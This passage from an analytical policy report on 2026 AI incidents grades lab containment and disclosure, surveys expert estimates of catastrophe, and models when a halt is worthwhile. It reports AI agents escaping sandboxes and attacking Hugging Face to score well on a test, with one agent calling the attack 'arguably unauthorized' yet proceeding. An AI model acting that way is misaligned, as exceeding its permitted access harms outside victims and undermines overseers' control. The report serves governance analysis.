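| Containment | Not met before August, better since | Not met: a model reached the internet again in September | Outside verification of the fixes |
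| Disclosure | Met by Anthropic for its breaches; only partly met by OpenAI | Not met: victims learned of some breaches months later | Details of most incidents OpenAI has reported privately |
| Outside review | Partly met: real access, but on terms the company set | Not met: no outsider had to approve a restart | Independent findings on root causes |
| Willingness to stop | Met: both stopped work at some cost | Not met: both continued without showing that the risk was very low | Whether either would stop for many months |
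| Proof of low risk | Not required, but safeguards must match the risk | Not met | A stated risk tolerance and a checked estimate of residual risk |

Containment is the clearest failure under the moderate standard. Safeguards proportionate to the risk should at least include the monitors a company already has. OpenAI left its monitors off while testing the hacking ability of a highly capable model whose usual protections had been removed. Anthropic did not check that its test environments were offline or watch the tests as they ran, though neither precaution required a scientific breakthrough.

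A moderate judge's verdict on OpenAI's containment since August depends on how much weight to give the September escape. OpenAI noticed the escape, contained it and stopped training, as a company that had learned from a mistake would. But the model escaped through a configuration error soon after a two-week effort to harden the company's research environments. A moderate judge could reasonably withhold a pass until an outsider has tested the repairs.

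Disclosure is also hard to grade because much of it was private. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the public knows the details of only a few cases. Private warnings let victims repair their systems, but outsiders can't judge from them how serious the incidents were or whether they are becoming more common.

The pauses come closest to meeting the strict standard, because OpenAI stopped training when it wasn't sure it could continue safely, but it fell short when it restarted. Finding and fixing flaws shows that a system is safer than before, without showing how many flaws remain. The strict standard would have required OpenAI to keep training paused until it could give good reason to think the remaining risk was very low.

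Neither column covers the whole industry. Google and Meta took part in METR's pilot, but there is much less public evidence of how they, xAI or the Chinese developers would handle a similar breach.

### What people concluded from the year

Defenders of current practice can point to OpenAI's summer pause, which the company described as acting on its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. One company's disclosure also led a competitor to search its own records, find three breaches and warn the victims, though no law required the search. That is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can improve safety across companies, but weaker evidence that companies catch problems in time, since Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did and nobody detected the Medicare breach for weeks.

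Critics think the incidents show that the public depends too much on the companies. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that "we're relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening". One investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. On this view, the damage was limited largely because the agents were only trying to get a good test score.

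OpenAI has a partial answer, because the agents were running without the protections that its customers' models have. It later found that its production setup could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. Even a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 attackers. The number might have been lower, because agents recruited each other, but a single agent can do serious damage and post instructions for the rest.

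Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, disagrees with them about what the incidents mean. According to Infostart, he declined to sign the scientists' October letter because he thinks recent incidents point mainly to engineering errors, not to an existential risk from AI. Anthropic's breaches fit this view well, since a correctly configured test would have kept Claude offline. Much of the Hugging Face attack fits it too, because OpenAI did not monitor the supposedly isolated agents and let them share a service with known and unknown flaws.

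But engineering errors don't explain why the agents used the openings they found, because other agents with the same opportunity refused to take part. One agent at OpenAI reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, yet treated it as a way to reach its goal. LeCun could reply that companies can train such behaviour away or contain it, as they would any other fault. OpenAI is trying to do both, and if he is right, serious incidents should become rarer even as its models become more capable.

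## Why do experts reach different verdicts from the same facts?

LeCun and the scientists who signed the October letter know roughly the same facts about the incidents of 2026, so another incident report probably wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Even people who agree on how dangerous AI is can disagree on whether a company should keep developing it. One may think a worse company would take its place if it stopped, while another may think governments could stop all the companies at once.

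### Agreement on practices

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey on what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The survey went to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. On average, 85.2% of them agreed with each of its 50 statements and 4.6% disagreed. 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict how people use them and have testers attack them.

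Company staff agreed more than academics, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from -2 to 2. Disagreement was highest (16.2%) with the statement that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability, since avoiding them would limit progress itself.

Schuett and colleagues chose respondents partly for their availability, and the survey is over three years old. Respondents could also agree easily, because most of the statements named a practice without specifying how well a company must do it or what result should stop a release.

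Researchers also agree on much of what they still need to find out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out priorities that its contributors share. They also agree that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" without good policies.

### Disagreement on how much safety is enough

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) came closest to asking directly about adequacy in *AI and the Future of National Security*. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, they surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had worked in government. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050 and gave the highest chance they would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above their own limit. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the survey, explains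 in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) that a catastrophe meant at least 10 million deaths and that the limit was the risk respondents would accept to keep America's lead in AI.

This suggests that many of them think the current path is too dangerous, but "at or above" includes anyone who gave the same number for both risks. Someone who expects a 5% risk and accepts 5% finds the current path acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also found their respondents "deeply split" on how much risk is acceptable. They recruited through professional networks, which may have attracted people already worried about AI, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the survey. But the survey closed the day before Hugging Face announced its intrusion, so the summer's incidents can't explain the result.

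Nobody seems to have asked a large group of experts what evidence would be enough to continue. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying American and Chinese experts as a first step towards agreeing on that, but predicts "many contradictory responses and no clear majority". If that prediction is right, experts agree much more on practices than on the level of safety those practices must achieve. There is better evidence that they agree on practices than that they disagree on the level of safety.

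### How likely is a catastrophe?

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity. The estimates range from 0% (LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with Hinton at about 50%.

Surveys give less extreme numbers, but they define catastrophe differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study that asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. In a Delphi study, people answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel that includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes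 an earlier project by the same institute that paired 11 sceptics with 11 people who were very concerned.

| Study | What counted as a catastrophe | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, a loss above $100 billion or comparable harm | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities alone |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | At least 10 million deaths | By 2050 | 40% of respondents said at least 5% |
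| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | More than 10% of humanity dying within five years | By 2050 | 1% if AI progresses slowly, 5% if rapidly (median expert) |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years | By 2100 | 0.12% among sceptics, 20% among the concerned (medians) |

The definition of disaster can matter more than the choice of experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel about a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, the median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very high answers can raise, and warn that their figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies.

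In their study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations add no new precautions. With what the study called pragmatic mitigations, the number fell to five, including dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The experts therefore expected realistic precautions to help a lot but still leave a risk that no regulator of nuclear power or aviation would accept.

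### Why argument changes so few minds

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to know why forecasters still disagree after long discussion. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They read, argued and held video calls, and by the end each side could summarise the other's case well. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

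The participants then looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To illustrate a fairly informative question, the researchers describe a sceptic who starts at 1%. The reassuring answer lowers this person's estimate to 0.4%, and the alarming one raises it to about 3.4%, still far below 20%.

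Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers the simpler explanation that many AI experts don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly machine-learning researchers, and 111 answered. One cluster of respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means to them, such as resources and survival.

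Teaching people these ideas might narrow the gap a little. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may come before the knowledge. Rosenberg's sceptics also learned the arguments thoroughly and hardly changed their minds. Neither study shows how experts in general are divided, since Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who disagreed with each other, and only about ten of Field's respondents were safety researchers.

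A person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine their verdict. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, Altman, Amodei and Musk have each mentioned a risk of roughly 10% to 25%, and all three kept building AI. But one of Rosenberg's sceptics thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

### How soon do dangerous systems arrive?

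Much of the disagreement in Rosenberg's study was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups were fairly close on the chance of a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, which the concerned put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

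How quickly people expect change to happen affects what they want from a safety standard. Someone who expects gradual change over four centuries can let regulators learn from accidents, as they did with aircraft. Someone who expects it to take about 20 years has to ask whether a rule written after the first serious accident would come too late.

In 2026, experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive. The national security practitioners expected AGI-like systems around 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039. Some of the 18-year difference probably comes from different definitions. The institute's is demanding, requiring a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than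 five times as much.

Some of the disagreement is real and can already be checked against events. The institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This is only one benchmark, but it suggests that the panel may also be underestimating the pace of progress in its other forecasts.

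### What happens if one developer stops?

A small model with invented numbers shows how people who agree on the danger can still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose everyone accepts that:

- if Developer A proceeds, the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 5%;
- if Developer A stops alone, it is 6%, because the less careful Developer B takes the lead;
- if all developers halt together, it is 1%.

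Two experts can agree on every number and still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree only about whether a joint halt is possible. An expert who thinks it is impossible will compare 5% with 6% and tell Developer A to continue, while one who thinks it is possible will compare 5% with 1% and call continuing reckless.

Most people are somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that other developers follow if Developer A stops first. The chance of catastrophe if A stops first is then q × 1% + (1 − q) × 6%, or 6% − q × 5%. This is lower than the 5% risk from continuing only if q is above 20%. If q is 10%, for example, stopping first gives a 5.5% risk, which is worse than continuing.

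Developer A can also keep working while offering to stop if everyone else does. If that offer has the same 10% chance of success, the risk is 4.6%. Any chance of success makes the offer better than simply continuing, so a moderate and a strict judge who accept these numbers should both want Developer A to make it. They could still disagree about whether the offer is enough, because a company that stops first may be more persuasive than one that only promises to. Stopping first would be the better choice only if it had more than a 28% chance of getting the others to stop, compared with 10% for the offer.

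Experts are mostly pessimistic about a joint halt. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that only 5% of the foreign policy experts they surveyed expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI. The experts considered a US-China agreement the most likely route to binding rules, and more than 70% considered a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* recorded limited optimism among its participants about most legal measures, and they became more sceptical over the three rounds of questions.

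There are, however, some signs that governments might agree to a halt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium could soon be in countries' own interest, and cites how quickly governments came to take AI risk seriously. But founding a safety institute is much easier than giving up a technological lead, so that response is better evidence of concern than of willingness to stop. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Restricting one release would fall far short of a joint halt, but it would show that governments can constrain AI developers.

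At the World Economic Forum in 2026, for example, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. In the model's terms, they would prefer the 1% option but believe they are choosing between 5% and 6%. If every company and government assumes that the others won't agree, nobody will propose an agreement and find out whether they would.

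### What does delay cost?

So far the model includes no loss from a joint halt. If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, as in the earlier calculation, each year of delay would mean the deaths of 0.125% of the 8 billion people alive. We can then add the two kinds of loss by measuring both as the expected share of people alive today who would die. If Developer A stops alone, Developer B still delivers the benefits, so no deaths result from delay.

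| Option | Loss from catastrophe | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Stop alone | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Joint halt for 10 years | 1% | 1.25% | 2.25% |
| Joint halt for 40 years | 1% | 5% | 6% |

A joint halt now is better than proceeding only if it lasts less than 32 years. A cautious person could therefore support a ten-year halt but oppose one with no clear way to end.

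The deaths caused by delay also make the size of the risk matter. A sceptic who thinks all three risks are a hundred times smaller, at 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.01%, would rank the options exactly as before if delay caused no deaths. But the halt would now save only 0.04% of people, or 3.2 million, so if delay causes 10 million deaths a year, the halt stops being worthwhile after about four months.

Experts tend to think AI's benefits will be worth having. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts did not say how much of that benefit a delay would lose. Few seem to resent safety work itself, since only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that it often slows important progress and wastes time. The argument about lost benefits is mostly about halts,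 and much less about tests and safeguards.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Defenders of a strict standard want developers to prove that their models are safe, while moderates would let them continue until there is evidence of danger. Suppose that after testing, Developer A's new model seems equally likely to carry a 0.1% or a 10% risk of catastrophe. Nobody has shown the model to be either safe or dangerous, so moderates would let Developer A continue and defenders of a strict standard would object.

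Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar split in what people count as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics distrusted such arguments as a way of predicting the future and wanted to see AI systems do dangerous things. The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so a prediction of rapid extinction would need strong evidence. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, so they thought strong evidence was needed for the claim that humans could live safely beside a more intelligent species.

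The same finding can support both sides. In the national security survey, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Almost half (48%) said it "depends entirely on implementation", and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. A moderate would conclude that developers must implement their controls well and let outsiders check them, while a strict judge would conclude that nobody should run such agents until someone has shown that the controls work.

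### Whose claims can people trust?

Outsiders often have to rely on what companies tell them, and many don't want to. Several of the security practitioners worried that officials without technical knowledge depend on industry claims they can't check. Some thought companies exaggerate what their models can do, which is different from fearing that companies hide danger. Brandt and Segal report that one of their experts' main concerns was regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

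Some companies could gain from stricter rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Kristy Loke of King's College London called it "very suspicious timing" that American developers want to slow frontier AI development just as cheaper Chinese models undercut them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". Both also thought the companies' safety concerns were genuine.

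Other companies gain if the rules stay weak. Mistral makes openly downloadable models and objected to how the AI Safety Index treats them. A company that is behind has a reason to oppose any rule that would slow it down as it tries to catch up. Every frontier developer that needs investors also has a reason to say that its safeguards are good enough for it to continue development.

The companies accuse each other of this too. Rivals have criticised Anthropic for being too willing to let AI systems make decisions that people should make. Business Standard reported that Amodei called some of their messaging "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they defend human control while selling products that automate more work. Anthropic also sells such products, so its statements deserve the same scrutiny.

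Campaigners have interests too, even when they have nothing to sell. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, publishes the best-known scorecard and paid for the national security survey. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long supported work on AI risk, funded Rosenberg's project, and its staff helped find the concerned participants. People who have warned of extinction for years would also find it hard to say they were wrong.

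Members of the safety community have noticed the problem themselves. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* complained of an "echo chambre". The respondent wrote that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain beliefs, told them to read memos arguing for those beliefs, and then polled them. The respondent guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field.

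A speaker's motive is a good reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show the claim is false. Statements that hurt the speaker's case are usually more credible. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. MIRI's researchers, who want a halt, admitted that a Chinese company could soon catch up if the United States paused alone.

### Did safety advocates ever say what would be enough?

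Joshua Achiam, a long-time researcher at OpenAI, complains instead that safety advocates never produced standards a company could use to decide whether to release a model. He has also criticised the thresholds based on computing power that advocates often proposed.

He has some support on the second point. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warned that the computing used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with fourfold or fivefold a year for pretraining. If reasoning training keeps producing large gains for little computing, a future model could stay well below a legal threshold and still be far more capable than the people who set it expected.

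Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that the thresholds were meant only as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends, and not to decide releases. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends them as the best available way to spare smaller developers the burden of regulation. Epoch AI's criticism matters even if the threshold is only a filter, because a bad filter can miss a dangerous model.

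The broader complaint is also partly wrong, as Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice and Stelling and colleagues' criteria for safety frameworks show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), which had contributors from more than 20 organisations, proposed rigorous outside assessments of the leading companies' safety and security practices.

But Achiam is right that none of this gives a developer an agreed threshold. A release manager at Developer A could follow every practice that Schuett's experts endorsed and still not know whether a residual risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is low enough. Advocates of a strict standard could help by naming a maximum acceptable risk, as Stuart Russell has, and so could the companies, which know their own models best. Safety research alone cannot supply the number, because it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept.

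### Which differences could evidence narrow?

Evidence should help most with the practical questions. Outside auditors can check whether a company's safeguards work as it claims, which would make trust less important. Inspectors can test whether they would notice a secret training run. Observers can see how competitors respond when one company slows down, though Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more may be too short to reveal much.

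Forecasts of when dangerous systems will arrive can improve as well, because some can be checked within a year. Estimates of the chance of catastrophe are harder to improve. Rosenberg's participants expected the answer to even a very good question to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their estimates by 2030, although the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates. The incidents of 2026 are closer to such demonstrations than anything they had seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful.

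Where the burden of proof should lie depends partly on evidence, since people can check how well theoretical warnings about AI have predicted what models later did. It also depends on how bad it is to hold back a safe system compared with releasing a dangerous one. Two people who agree on how likely each mistake is may still disagree about this.

How much risk to accept, and on whose behalf, is mostly a matter of values. In the model, a joint halt stopped being worthwhile after 32 years because the calculation counted only people alive today. Given the same facts, someone who also counts the people who would be born over the following centuries could support a much longer halt, and a patient with a disease that AI might cure in ten years could want no halt.
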